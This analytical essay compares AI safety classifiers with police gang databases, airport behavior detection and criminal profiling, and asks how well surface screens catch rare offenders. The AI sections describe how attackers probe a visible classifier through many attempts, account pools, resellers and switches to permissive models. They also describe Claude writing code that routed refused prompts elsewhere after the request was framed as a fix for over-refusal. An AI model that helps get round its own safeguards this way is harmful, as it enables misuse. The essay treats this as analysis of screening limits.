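If each attempt independently has a 1 percent chance of evading the classifier, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. To keep that chance below 5 percent, the developer would have to reduce the chance per attempt to about 0.05 percent. Lowering the classifier's threshold could achieve this, but it would also block more harmless requests. When blocks are visible, the attacker knows after each attempt whether it succeeded or whether to try again. If the safeguard is hidden, the attacker may not know whether an answer is genuine or deliberately weak, and so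 learns less from repeated attempts.

In 2005, Lowd and Meek measured how much it helps spammers to test their messages against a filter. Across the two filters they studied, spammers had to add about 150 words to get half of the blocked messages through without testing, but only about 30 with it.

Anthropic describes similar probing of Claude in its September 2026 threat report. An AI lab trying to copy the model's reasoning sent more than 12,000 test requests, each using a different technique. Claude's safeguards rejected the vast majority, but the lab then ran a larger campaign using the techniques that had worked. The lab wanted to train a competing model, not to cause physical harm, but anyone with a list of forbidden questions could automate the same process.

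Limiting the number of attempts would also help. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, someone who gets only 10 attempts has about a 10 percent chance of succeeding at least once. But a well-funded attacker can use many accounts. Anthropic says operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba had one pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts and quickly switched to another pool when Anthropic banned those accounts.

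Hidden safeguards seriously disadvantage the harmless users they wrongly flag, who get a worse answer without knowing it and so have no reason to complain or look elsewhere. This also makes it hard for outsiders to check the claim of very few false positives. Anthropic's argument explains why a visible classifier may need a wider safety margin, but not how wide. The right margin depends on how many attackers probe the classifier and how much the extra blocking slows them down.

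### What Anthropic recorded in 2026

Anthropic's threat report covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one of them, an attempt to copy a model's abilities, used Fable or Mythos. Anthropic partly credits the safeguards on those models for this. But many of the operations got substantial help from older Claude models, so the people running them may not have needed Fable.

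The five biological cases show how differently the classifiers treated research that raised similar concerns.

| Subject of the research | What the classifiers did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Making the chikungunya virus more transmissible | Blocked all the related requests, as far as Anthropic could tell | The platform behind the request sent refused prompts to other companies' models |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Blocked the work on stronger models | The researcher used two of Anthropic's weakest models for weeks |
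| How orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, evade immunity | Allowed it | Opus 5 drafted a full grant application in about an hour |
| Cataloguing and redesigning venom components | Mostly allowed it, by design | Anthropic banned the account for evading its location rules |
| Redesigning toxins for a national research program | Mostly allowed it, by design | Anthropic banned the account for breaking the same rules |

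Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists intended harm. The bird flu research could help health authorities recognize a dangerous strain in nature or help someone create one. The venom project had an explicit medical goal, but its catalogue included components that could be used to paralyse people. Anthropic says its classifier let the last two projects through because it was meant to stop novices from making known weapons, not experts from studying new compounds.

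Anthropic concludes that in highly technical dual-use research, a classifier cannot both allow beneficial work and prevent harm, because it cannot reliably identify the user's intent. The company also says that openly stated malice often indicates an unsophisticated actor, since more capable ones can make their requests look beneficial. The person making the request may also be sincere. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program, which employed thousands of researchers. Most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive work, so even a classifier that correctly identified their intent would not have flagged them.

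Other cases in the report had no suspicious text to disguise. One company used Claude to write messages for fake profiles on more than 20 dating apps. At least 25,000 people talked to these profiles in two weeks. The instructions looked like those for an ordinary role-playing service, and no single exchange revealed that the company was deceiving its customers about who was writing. In another case, a buyer in Moscow sought goods with both civilian and military uses. Anthropic notes that each request, such as one for a price quote, looked mundane.

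Anthropic's classifiers blocked many requests from a group in Yemen that was developing guided weapons, but the group hid what its software was for and still received enough help to work on a rocket's guidance system. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and went back to Claude within hours to work out what had gone wrong. By the time Anthropic banned the accounts, the group had built simulation tools that ran without Claude.

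### Moving to a model without the classifier

An attacker who meets a strong classifier can avoid it rather than try to get prompts past it. In the chikungunya case, Anthropic banned the accounts behind the platform in May 2026, but the operator regained access within days. The platform later sent biology questions directly to more permissive models, and its developers wrote a test that failed if a prompt Claude normally rejects reached Claude. Claude wrote much of the code for this system, which the developers had described to it as a fix for excessive refusals.

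Sometimes the classifier isn't running, as happened on Anthropic's human feedback platforms. According to The Next Web, a setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the recording of flagged conversations there, so staff could find misuse later only by reviewing the raw transcripts. Most people with access could hold open-ended conversations. Anthropic concedes that a malicious person could probably have gained access by getting a job with one of its vendors.

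Few attackers could have known that the classifiers were missing, so the lack of clearly concerning misuse in this traffic is weak evidence that their absence made no difference. However robust a classifier is in tests, it can't detect misuse in traffic that never reaches it, and red-teaming the classifier would not have revealed this gap.

Most attackers have easier options than getting hired by a vendor. They can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers without monitoring by its developer. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reported in July that underground markets were also selling jailbroken models, custom models and AI-powered hacking services.

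The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency, reported that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agency attributed the falling cost of these attacks largely to hacking frameworks combined with either cheap open models or illegal resellers of access to commercial ones. Security testers had originally built these frameworks for legitimate work. The agency also said the attacks exploited no new kinds of weakness.

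A commercial developer's classifier doesn't affect people who run an open model. It does affect people who buy resold access, because their requests go to the same guarded model, but the developer sees only the reseller's account. Anthropic found one reseller serving more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. Banning that account would inconvenience all the customers without identifying any of them.

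The effect of a block therefore depends on how much worse the attacker's next-best model is. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro was comparable on cybersecurity tasks to Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. In AISI's 2025 tests, open models had lagged by 6 to 10 months. If an attacker can wait five months for a free model of the same ability, blocking them delays the attack by at most that long.

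Open models may take longer to catch up with the strongest models. AISI cautions that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat the recent jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Even a few months' delay can be valuable if defenders use it to find and repair the flaws that a stronger model would reveal. But this benefit comes from keeping attackers away from the strongest models, so blocking requests that a free model can already answer adds very little.

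### Why caught cases cannot give a miss rate

Enforcement records contain only the cases that were caught, so they can't be used alone to calculate a miss rate. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026. The miss rate would be about 1 percent if 8 similar accounts had escaped detection, and 91 percent if 8,000 had. A rise in bans could mean that misuse increased, detection improved, or both.

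The caught cases are also unlikely to resemble the missed ones. Mishcon de Reya reports that 67.3 percent of the 832 accounts had used AI to write malware. This may be because most malicious users do so, or because malware is easier to recognize than research on a company the user plans to attack. If attackers who disguise their activity better are harder to catch, a profile based on caught accounts will make the typical attacker look more careless than they are.

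Calculating a miss rate from the five biological cases is just as misleading. The classifiers let three through, but Anthropic chose the cases as illustrations, and two of those three were outside what the classifier was designed to block. Since Anthropic doesn't know whether any of the researchers meant harm, nobody can say which of the five were misses.

A company could estimate how many abusive accounts its classifier misses by using capture-recapture, a method biologists use to estimate the size of an animal population they can't count. Suppose the classifier identifies 100 abusive accounts, investigators following outside tips identify 50, and 25 accounts are on both lists. The classifier found half of the investigators' cases. If the two methods are independent, it probably found half of all cases, so there would be 100 × 50 / 25 = 200 abusive accounts and a miss rate of 50 percent.

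The difficulty is again that the two lists may not be independent. If careless users are more likely to appear on both, the lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low. Careful users whom neither method can detect would not affect the calculation, however many there were. Still, the estimate would give a useful minimum, and investigators who work from tips or payment records would probably make different mistakes from a classifier that reads text.

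Red-teaming avoids part of the problem because the testers' aims are known and every attempt is recorded, but its miss rate applies only to those testers and questions. Testers found one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts on the final system in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. That rate isn't the share of real attackers the system would miss, because most of the attempts were steps in a search and the person who found the vulnerability could have used it repeatedly.

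### Which attackers a surface screen stops

A screen based on wording and topic is most useful against people who ask openly and give up when refused. This group may include some dangerous people, since anger, haste or mental illness can make someone careless. The screen can also stop novices who try harder but need many accurate answers in a row, because each time they disguise a question they risk getting a wrong answer and not recognizing it.

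The best classifier with published test results withstood 30 hours of testing before a paid tester found a serious vulnerability. That much work may deter a curious teenager, but a skilled and patient criminal group could do it in less than a week. Such a group will make the effort only if the guarded model is much better than the alternatives. Scientists in a state weapons program may not be blocked at all if their work looks like ordinary research and falls outside the blocked topics.

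The number of answers an attacker needs matters as much as the attacker's skill. Building a weapon may take dozens of correct answers, so a classifier has many chances to interrupt the work. A poisoner may need only one answer, and a classifier can block it only by also blocking pharmacists who ask the same question.

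## What audits of police gang databases found

Police screened people by outward signs long before AI companies screened requests, and public auditors have checked some of the results. A gang database lists people whom police suspect of belonging to or associating with a street gang. Officers consult it when they stop someone or look for a suspect, and other agencies can often search it too. A person can be listed without a criminal conviction.

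### How people get on a list

CalGang, a database that police forces across California share, had ten criteria for entry in 2015, and an officer generally had to affirm that a person met at least two. The California State Auditor counted how often agencies used each criterion when they first entered someone.

| Criterion | Share of first entries |
|---|---|
| Admitted being a gang member | 58% |
| Seen with documented gang members | 44% |
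| Has gang tattoos | 43% |
| Seen in gang areas | 30% |
| Seen in gang dress | 25% |
| Admitted membership in a jail interview | 24% |
| Arrested for an offence consistent with gang activity | 11% |
| Displayed gang symbols or hand signs | 7% |
| Named by a reliable informant | 6% |
| Named by an untested informant | 1% |

Only one of the ten criteria refers to a crime, and agencies used it for about one entry in nine. Admitting gang membership is much better evidence than wearing a certain jacket, provided the person really made the admission. But a teenager who lives in a gang's territory could meet two criteria by walking home with a neighbour. *The Potential Costs of Police Databases* (Petering, 2015) quotes a youth worker who thought it "almost impossible to avoid meeting these criteria" for young people in such areas.

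Boston uses points. The Boston Police Department's *Rule 335, Associative Violence Information System* (2025) lists 18 items, including these:

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Court documents | 9 |
| Listing by another police agency | 9 |
| Gang tattoo | 8 |
| Person's own admission | 8 |
| Being a victim or target in a conflict with a rival group | 8 (3 in custody) |
| Gang clothing or other identifiers | 4 |
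| Association recorded in a police incident report | 4 each time |
| Field contact with a listed person | 2 each time |
| Anonymous tip | 1 |

The rule doesn't include a source for these weights. According to The New Bedford Light's *New Bedford PD unveils new policy for labeling gang members*, a gang tattoo is worth eight points in Boston but four in New Bedford, another Massachusetts city. This difference suggests the weights are based on judgement rather than data on how often members and non-members have such tattoos.

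Because another agency's listing is worth nine points, errors in one database can also spread to another. Boston requires the other agency's process to be at least as rigorous as its own, but someone that agency listed by mistake would need only one field contact to pass ten points.

### How Boston's label can spread through friendships

Under the Boston Police Department's *Rule 335* (2017), six points made someone a "gang associate" and ten made them a "gang member". Each field contact with a listed person was worth two points, so three contacts were enough for the first label and five for the second. CommonWealth Magazine reported that the listed person could be a relative. The ACLU of Massachusetts, a civil liberties group that sued for records about the database, described a detained youth whose points came entirely from reports that he had been with other young people whom police considered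 gang members.

The Boston Police Department has since tightened the rule twice. Its *Rule 335, Gang Assessment Database* (2021) dropped the six-point category and stopped officers from relying on field contacts alone. Since May 2025, ten points have only made a person eligible for inclusion. An analyst must also review the case, a supervisor must approve it, and police must reasonably suspect the person of taking part in a violent group's crimes within the past five years.

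Association can still supply all ten points. Suppose police list Andre because of court documents and a tattoo. His cousin Ben appears with him in two incident reports and one field contact, which gives Ben 4 + 4 + 2 = 10 points. If a supervisor approves Ben's entry, Ben's classmate Carl, who has never met Andre, starts getting points whenever officers record him with Ben, even though the only evidence besides association is about Andre.

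The effect grows as police list more people. Suppose Carl has four points from one incident report, and officers record ten field contacts with him over several years. He reaches ten points if he is with a listed companion in at least three of those contacts. If the chance of this is 10 percent for each contact, independently of the others, he has a 7 percent chance of reaching ten points. If police list more of his friends and the chance per contact rises to 30 percent, his chance of reaching ten points rises to 62 percent, even though his behavior hasn't changed.

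The 2025 review could keep out people who have ten points but take no part in group crime, since the rule forbids entering them. How often it does so depends on what the reviewers look at. If they mostly read the reports that produced the points, they will tend to make the same mistakes as the officers, just as a follow-up check that reads the same text as the first classifier tends to repeat its errors.

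### California: missing evidence and misread evidence

The California State Auditor published the most detailed audit of a gang database in August 2016. It examined CalGang, which then held records on more than 150,000 people. The auditors took 25 people's records from each of four law enforcement agencies and compared every criterion in them with the arrest reports, field notes and interviews that were supposed to support it.

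The auditors found inadequate support for 131 of the 563 criteria, or 23 percent. Many people had more criteria than they needed, so only 13 of the 100 people lacked adequate grounds for being in the database. Seven of the 13 came from Sonoma County. The auditors chose the agencies partly for their location and size, so 13 percent is not an estimate for the whole state.

| Criterion | Checked | Unsupported |
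|---|---|---|
| Admitted being a gang member | 136 | 31 |
| Has gang tattoos | 104 | 16 |
| Seen with documented gang members | 98 | 28 |
| Arrested for a gang-type offence | 70 | 29 |
| Seen in gang dress | 33 | 7 |
| Named by a reliable informant | 11 | 8 |

The unsupported admissions are the most troubling, because an admission should be the strongest criterion on the list. In some cases, the person had denied being a member, according to the files. Sonoma listed one man partly for admitting membership in a jail interview, but he had said then that he was not currently in the gang and had asked not to be housed with it. The only supported criterion was that he had been seen with gang members, and the only evidence for that was that an officer had noticed him in the garage of a house that a documented member had left.

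The auditors found no arrest behind nine of the 29 unsupported arrest entries. The other 20 involved common offences, such as drug possession or violating probation. Some agencies defended unsupported entries with circular reasoning. Sonoma's administrator defended one of these arrest entries by saying that "possession of ammunition by a gang member is a gang crime", which assumes the gang membership that the arrest was supposed to help establish. When the auditors could find no informant behind a Los Angeles entry, the administrator there replied that the reliable source was the officer making the determination.

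A search of the full database found 42 people whose recorded birth dates made them less than a year old when police added them. Agencies had listed 28 of them partly for admitting to being gang members. Police had presumably mistyped the birth dates of older people, so the finding is mainly evidence that the records were poorly checked.

Typing errors could still harm people by keeping them in CalGang too long. The database was supposed to delete people five years after the date entered for the latest evidence against them. The auditors found 628 people with deletion dates more than five years away, including 257 who were due to stay for over a century. One person's evidence was dated in the year 9992. A separate software fault had kept three people in the database for seven to 13 years too long.

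### Chicago: designations without reasons

The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Review of Chicago Police Department’s “Gang Database”* (2019) describes gang information scattered across many forms and computer systems, with no single database. The inspectors interviewed police, observed training and analysed the department's arrest data. Their main figures come from Gang Arrest Cards, which officers fill in when they arrest someone they consider a gang member. The cards covered 134,242 people over 20 years.

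Police had never given a reason for designating 15,648 of these people, or 11.7 percent, according to passages from the report reproduced in Techdirt's *Chicago PD's Gang Database Is A Horrific Mess* (2019). The cards named no gang for 15,174 people, some of whom may also be in the first group. Another 21,380 people had more than one date of birth on file, and some officers had entered insults in the occupation field.

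More than 500 outside agencies had access to the data. ProPublica reported that the police could not give the inspectors a full list of them. An error could therefore spread to agencies where Chicago could not correct it.

The Chicago Police Department agreed with most of the findings and promised a new system. Two years later, the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Follow-Up Inquiry on CPD’s “Gang Database”* (2021) concluded that the department had made minimal progress and was still using the old data. Police had told the inspectors that gang designations often become inaccurate as soon as officers record them. The department had not explained how it would keep the new system more up to date.

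### New York and London

New York's Department of Investigation examined the city's gang database in 2023. The database listed about 16,000 people, 99 percent of them Black or Hispanic. The department criticized how police documented and reviewed entries, but it could not establish that being listed had itself harmed the people it looked at. People on such lists often attract police attention for other reasons too, so it is hard to tell which reason led to a particular stop.

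London's Gangs Matrix scored each person on it for risk of violence. In 2018, the UK's Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, accepted that the police had a valid purpose in keeping it but found serious breaches in how they used it. The Matrix did not clearly separate victims of gang crime from offenders. Some boroughs also kept informal lists of people they had removed, so removal did not always end the monitoring. The Metropolitan Police stopped using the Matrix in 2024.

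Some criteria contributed to the confusion of victims with offenders. Boston still gives up to eight points to a person whom a rival group has targeted. Police have a sensible reason to record such people, who may be in danger or may retaliate, but the record also counts toward a label that other agencies may read as an accusation.

### Who is on the lists

In CalGang, 65 percent of people were Hispanic, 21 percent Black and 8 percent white. In Chicago, 95 percent of the people on the arrest cards were Black or Latino. The Charles Hamilton Houston Institute (2021), which campaigns for racial justice, reported that 97.7 percent of the people in Boston's database were people of color.

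These figures alone don't show how many people are wrongly listed, because gang membership may be unevenly distributed. But police can only record what they see, so they will list more people where they patrol more. Thirteen of Chicago's 77 community areas produced over half of its Gang Arrest Cards, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *OIG Finds a Lack of Controls and Procedural Fairness Protections*. When Esbensen and Winfree surveyed eighth-grade students in 11 American cities in the 1990s, about a quarter of those who said they were in a gang were white. These students were much younger than the people in police files, but the survey suggests that the lists may miss white members as well as include too many others.

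CalGang is a rough test of whether tighter rules change a gang database's racial makeup. California put its justice department in charge of the database in 2018 and introduced detailed regulations in 2020. The regulations now prohibit listing children under 13, and records of minors expire after three years. The California Department of Justice reports that by September 2025, CalGang had shrunk to 9,948 records, less than a tenth of its former size. Its racial makeup had hardly changed. About 71 percent of the records were for Hispanic people, 21 percent for Black people and 6 percent for white people.

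### Notice and appeal

People can correct a false entry only if they know it exists. Chicago had no procedure for telling people about a gang designation or for letting them contest it. Since 2014, California has required police to notify minors and their parents before listing a minor on a shared database, but the auditors found that Los Angeles and Santa Ana had met the requirement in only 35 of 129 cases.

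Even families who received a letter learned little from it, because neither city told them which criteria their child had met. Some parents replied with character references from a school principal or church leader, but these were unlikely to rebut a claim the parents had not seen. In a statewide survey, agencies reported that families contested 47 of 1,705 listings and succeeded in 15 cases.

Because about a third of objections succeeded, the 97 percent of listings that nobody contested can't all be assumed correct. The error rate among all listed minors isn't necessarily a third, though, since families with a strong case are presumably more likely to object. How police handle an appeal also matters. Santa Ana assigned an investigator to gather background information and had an officer call the family, and it removed seven of the 19 minors whose listings drew objections. Los Angeles received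 five objections and removed nobody.

The notice law also led Sonoma and Santa Clara to stop adding minors altogether, and new entries for minors fell by 48 percent statewide in a year. Some agencies evidently preferred to list no minors rather than explain their reasons to parents. The auditors objected that this made the database less useful for protecting the public.

### What an audit of records can and can't show

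These audits tested whether police had documented an entry and followed their own rules, not whether the person was in a gang. The California auditors accepted an officer's statement that a tattoo, a place or a style of dress was gang-related, and objected only when the files contained no such statement. An entry that accurately described a teenager as wearing blue in a gang area would therefore pass even if the teenager was not in a gang, while an entry for an actual gang member would fail if the paperwork was missing.

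The sample of 100 could therefore contain fewer false positives than the 13 unsupported entries, or many more. Fabricated evidence is also a problem, because a false report looks just like a true one on file. In 2020, Los Angeles prosecutors charged several police officers with falsifying field interview cards to label people as gang members, and California's attorney general cut off access to the CalGang records that the city's police had created.

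The audits provide even less information about gang members who were missing from the lists. California's auditors planned to assess completeness but gave up because the data were too unreliable. Nobody can calculate a detection rate without knowing how many members the lists missed, or precision without knowing which of the people listed are members.

Katz, Webb and Schaefer came closer to testing validity in 2000. They compared young people on a police gang list in Mesa, Arizona, with others who had been in trouble with the law but were not on the list. Those on the list had more arrests, including for serious offences. Since both groups had been in trouble with the law, this is real evidence that the list did more than pick out teenagers by their clothes.

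The study still leaves room for doubt, because police may watch listed people more closely and arrest them more often for the same behaviour. Offending is also not the same as gang membership, and a list can have a high average arrest rate even if many people on it have done nothing.

### Do the lists help solve crimes?

Police mainly defend the databases as an aid to investigation. The California auditors describe a case in which an officer in Salinas used CalGang to find a murder suspect from a name, a physical description and a suspected gang affiliation. Witnesses then picked the man out of a set of photographs, and a court convicted him. The officer urged colleagues to record even minor contacts because any of them might help solve a murder.

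The police took a name from the database as a lead and then looked for other evidence, which is a better use of the data than treating an entry as proof of guilt. CalGang's rules required the same approach. Officers had to go to the underlying reports and could not use the database itself as a basis for expert opinion. But the auditors found at least four appeal cases that cited CalGang to support opinions about gang membership, and three agencies admitted using it to screen job applicants or military recruits.

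The success stories also come from satisfied users, and nobody has counted the searches that turned up nothing useful or identified the wrong person. Chicago's police superintendent called gang information vital to reducing violence but rejected the inspectors' recommendation for a public evaluation of whether it reduced violence.

Petering tried to compare the costs of CalGang's two kinds of error in Los Angeles. Running the database cost the city an estimated $412,000 a year. A Minnesota audit had found some kind of error in 14.6 percent of entries. Petering applied that rate to the 41,000 people listed in Los Angeles and estimated that 5,986 were false positives. If police charged and jailed one of them for a gang crime, it would cost up to $42,178 a year, including lost earnings.

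Multiplying the two figures gives about $252 million a year, but that assumes every one of these people went to jail because of the error, and an error in Minnesota could have been just a misspelled name. About ten wrongful jailings a year would cost as much as running the database. Petering cites an estimate of $1.58 million for the cost of a gang homicide, so preventing one would offset the cost of about 37 wrongful jailings. Whether CalGang was worth having depends on how many wrongful jailings it caused and how many homicides it prevented, and Petering had no data on either.

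As evidence that CalGang missed gang members, Petering used homicide statistics. Gang killings rose from 25 percent of the city's homicides in 1996, the year before CalGang started, to 70 percent in 2008. But gang killings were unusually low in 1996, at 175 compared with 408 the year before, and total homicides fell sharply over the period. Listed gang members can also commit murder, so a gang killing doesn't show that the database missed someone. Petering acknowledges that the analysis leaves out the database's benefits and cannot establish its effect on crime.

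### Do gang members hide the signs?

If police list people for their tattoos and clothes, careful gang members have a reason to avoid both. A Santa Ana police commander told the California auditors that giving families more specific reasons for a listing might encourage minors to stop certain behaviour purely to avoid detection. The concern is plausible, but it also counts against the criteria, because a sign that people can drop so easily without leaving the gang is not strong evidence of membership.

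There are no good measurements of how many gang members have hidden the visible signs that databases count as evidence. A fall in those signs among listed people would be hard to interpret, because fashions change and the members who hide the signs best are the least likely to be listed. Gang members who know the criteria have a reason to change their clothes, while a teenager who doesn't know that a jacket counts as evidence will keep wearing it.

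### Gang labels in immigration enforcement

A gang label can do the most harm in immigration cases, where the government doesn't have to prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt. ProPublica reported that federal immigration authorities searched Chicago's gang data more than 32,000 times. In 2018, immigration officials detained and deported an East Boston high school student after a police officer described him as a gang member in an incident report, according to The Bay State Banner's *Are there really 160 gangs in Boston*.

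In January 2022, the federal appeals court in Boston overturned a decision against Cristian Diaz Ortiz, a young asylum seeker from El Salvador. An immigration judge had disbelieved him largely because Boston police records labelled him a gang member. The appeals court found the records too unreliable to support that conclusion. The label was based on a point system, and he had received most of his points for being seen with other young people.

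The federal government also adopted a point system in 2025. In March, President Trump invoked the Alien Enemies Act, a wartime law from 1798, against alleged members of the Venezuelan gang Tren de Aragua, and the government flew more than 200 Venezuelan men to a prison in El Salvador. A scoring guide that emerged in court set the threshold for membership at eight points. A tattoo that officers thought showed loyalty to the gang was worth four points, and clothing or insignia they associated with it added another four. As a safeguard much like Boston's, officers were supposed to consult a supervisor and government lawyers if all the points came from symbols or associations.

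People who had studied the gang disputed that tattoos identify its members. Ronna Rísquez, a Venezuelan journalist who wrote a book about the gang, said its members had no identifying tattoo. If members are no more likely than other young Venezuelan men to have a crown or a rose on their arm, the tattoo adds four points to a man's score without being evidence of membership, and a supervisor who also trusts the tattoo won't catch the mistake. CBS News found no criminal record for about three-quarters of the men. That doesn't prove they weren't members, but the government had sent them to a foreign prison before they could contest the label in court. They remained there until a prisoner exchange in July.

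California now prohibits agencies from disclosing CalGang records for federal immigration enforcement unless a law or regulation requires it. The ban doesn't undo earlier disclosures, and it doesn't cover a federal officer's own conclusion that a tattoo indicates gang membership.

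## How well profiles predict rare offenders

The gang database audits mostly checked whether police had followed their own rules. A validity study has the harder task of measuring whether the people a profile picks out are more likely to offend than everyone else, and by how much.

### What a validity study needs

Suppose 80 percent of past hijackers paid cash for their tickets. If 80 percent of other passengers also pay cash, paying cash doesn't help identify hijackers. If only 1 percent do, paying cash multiplies the odds that someone is a hijacker by 80. Records of past hijackers show only how many hijackers paid cash, so telling these two cases apart requires a comparison group of harmless passengers.

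Researchers also have to choose their indicators before they see the results. Anyone who searches through enough traits will find some that most offenders share by chance. If researchers check 200 unrelated traits, each of which is found in half of all people, about four will appear in at least 10 of any 12 offenders.

Researchers need to know who offended, both among the people the profile flagged and among those it did not. They should investigate both groups equally thoroughly, preferably without knowing who belongs to which, because they would otherwise tend to find more of the offenders in the group they searched harder.

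Past offenders can also be a poor guide to the next one. During the Washington sniper attacks of 2002, data on earlier serial killers led many people to wrongly believe that the snipers were white (Martonosi and Barnett, *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?*, 2006).

### Behavior detection at American airports

The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) ran one of the largest programs of this kind. By 2012, about 3,000 officers at 176 airports were watching passengers for signs of stress, fear or deception, each worth a number of points. Passengers whose points reached a threshold were questioned and searched, and those who reached a second threshold were referred to a police officer. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, examined the evidence for the program in *Aviation Security* (2013). The program had cost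 about $900 million by then.

Four reviews that GAO consulted, covering more than 400 studies, found that people who watch for behavioral cues identify deception correctly about 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. One of the reviews found that people with training in fields such as law enforcement did no better than others. Most of this research tested whether people could spot a lie rather than someone planning an attack, and GAO found little research on hidden intentions.

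The program's best evidence was a 2011 Department of Homeland Security study. It compared 23,265 passengers officers had selected for their behavior with 71,589 they were supposed to select at random. Depending on the outcome measured, behavioral selection was 4 to 52 times as likely as random selection to find a "high-risk" passenger, such as one who had forged documents or whom police then arrested.

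GAO found several problems with the comparison. The officers knew which passengers they had selected at random and may have searched them less carefully. At one airport, officers called out numbers that felt random instead of following the procedure. Airports also collected 61 percent of the data on random passengers between July and September, but only 33 percent of the data on the other passengers, so the two groups may have contained different kinds of travellers.

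The scoring system created a larger problem for the arrest figures. Passengers whom officers selected for their behavior already had enough points for a search, while randomly selected passengers started at or near zero. Both groups needed the same total to be sent to the police. The first group therefore met the police more often and had more chances to be arrested. Most arrests in that group were for matters like outstanding warrants or drunkenness, which are weak evidence of whether the program could find a terrorist.

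In a smaller study of a similar program abroad, passengers whom officers had selected for their behavior were more likely to face further questioning than randomly selected passengers. The difference disappeared when the researchers compared the first group with passengers who had similar physical attributes. The researchers concluded that the first result came more from profiling appearance than from observing behavior.

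At 49 airports over two years, TSA officers selected about 61,000 passengers for extra screening and sent about 8,700 of them to the police, who arrested 365, or 0.6 percent of those selected. Terrorists are so rare that even a good screen would mostly stop harmless people, so the low rate doesn't prove that the signs officers looked for were useless. The differences between officers are stronger evidence against the signs. Some officers made no referrals in two years, while others averaged as many as 26 for every 160 hours of work. Most of the 25 officers GAO interviewed agreed that colleagues could interpret some of the signs differently.

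GAO recommended limiting the program's funding until TSA had valid evidence. The department rejected the recommendation and disputed GAO's analysis, but TSA later cut spending and shortened its list of signs. In GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017), auditors checked all 178 sources that TSA had cited for the 36 signs on the new list. Most were news articles, opinion pieces, presentations and the like. Only 20 reported original research, and of those, five fell short of accepted standards and 12 did not apply to the signs they were meant to support. The remaining three supported eight signs, and TSA had no valid evidence for the other 28.

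After more than a decade, TSA could not show that behavior detection worked, although neither audit showed that it fails. GAO noted in another report in 2017 that TSA did have data on how well some of its other measures performed, including explosives-detection dogs.

### Criminal profilers

Unlike people who screen for future offenders, criminal profilers start with a crime and try to infer the unknown offender's age, habits or personality from the evidence. Researchers test profilers by giving them material from a solved case and comparing their answers with those of other people, such as students or detectives. These tests have a comparison group and a known outcome, which most tests of screening lack.

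A 2007 meta-analysis of four such studies found that self-described profilers were better than other groups at predicting offenders' characteristics overall, but not at predicting how offenders had behaved during the crime. When the analysis counted experienced detectives as profilers, the overall advantage was marginal. The paper strongly recommended that police be cautious about using profilers at all.

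In *Taking Stock of Accuracy in Criminal Profiling*, Kocsis, Middledorp and Karpin (2008) objected that the evidence shows expert profilers decisively outperforming others. Snook, Eastwood and colleagues (2010) replied for the original team in *The Importance of Knowledge Cumulation and the Search for Hidden Agendas*. The largest advantage the team had found for profilers was a correlation of 0.32 (95 percent confidence interval 0.10 to 0.54), based on 447 participants, of whom only 19 were profilers.

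The evidence for profilers is a little stronger than the 2007 team's conclusion implies, since all of that interval is above zero. But the sample was only 19 people, and profilers who agree to a test may be better than those who refuse. A later review covered 426 publications on profiling from 1976 to 2016. According to the Crime and Justice Research Alliance, it found that research methods had improved and that reported accuracy ranged from moderate to strong, but that few studies had examined effectiveness.

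Even an accurate profile of this kind would be a poor screening tool. "A man in his thirties who lives nearby" may help detectives who have 20 suspects, one of whom is probably guilty. The same description fits tens of thousands of people in a city where nobody has yet committed the crime.

### Searching data for terrorists

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, US agencies hoped that computers could find terrorists by searching travel, financial and communication records for suspicious patterns. In 2008, a committee of the National Research Council, which advised the government on science, concluded that identifying terrorists automatically in this way was neither feasible nor a desirable goal for research.

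Banks also use profiles to detect stolen credit cards, and this works fairly well. They see many confirmed frauds, which often resemble each other, and customers soon tell them whether an alarm was right. Terrorist attacks are few and differ from one another, so they provide little data for training or testing a program. A bank can also correct a false alarm with a phone call, while a person wrongly suspected of terrorism may find it much harder to clear their name.

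The council accepted some uses of data analysis. Investigators who already have a suspect can use records to find the people that suspect calls or pays. This starts from evidence about one person, so it avoids searching the whole population for people who fit a profile. The council wanted agencies to show that any program worked before relying on it, and to treat a match as a lead for people to investigate.

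### Learning whom the profile lets through

A profile can stop working once offenders find out whom it ignores. *Carnival Booth* (Chakrabarti and Strauss, 2002) analysed CAPS, a system that US airlines used to choose passengers for closer inspection. Its criteria were secret, but passengers could tell when it had flagged them because someone searched their bags or sent them to a separate line.

A terrorist group could therefore send its members on ordinary flights, unarmed, and note who passed without extra checks. It would repeat the test with those members and give the real mission to one the system never flagged. The group wouldn't need to know why the system hadn't flagged that person.

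In their model, basic screening catches an armed attacker 25 percent of the time and a closer search 75 percent. The airport can search 8 percent of passengers closely. If it chooses all of them at random, its chance of catching the attacker is:

0.08 × 0.75 + 0.92 × 0.25 = 29 percent

If it uses a profile to choose 6 percent and picks the other 2 percent at random, an attacker who is certain to pass the profile faces only the random searches:

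0.02 × 0.75 + 0.98 × 0.25 = 26 percent

In simulations, the profile did worse than random selection once the terrorist group required four unflagged test flights before an attack. Changing how well the profile separated terrorists from other passengers made little difference.

The numbers support a weaker claim than the paper's title suggests. Using the profile instead of random selection lowers the airport's chance of catching attackers by three percentage points if their group has fully beaten the profile. Now suppose that, among attackers who had not tested the profile, it would flag half and the airport would catch 51 percent. The profile would then beat random selection unless about 88 percent of all attackers had found a way past it. Organized groups with members to spare may well evade it that often, but people acting alone probably would not.

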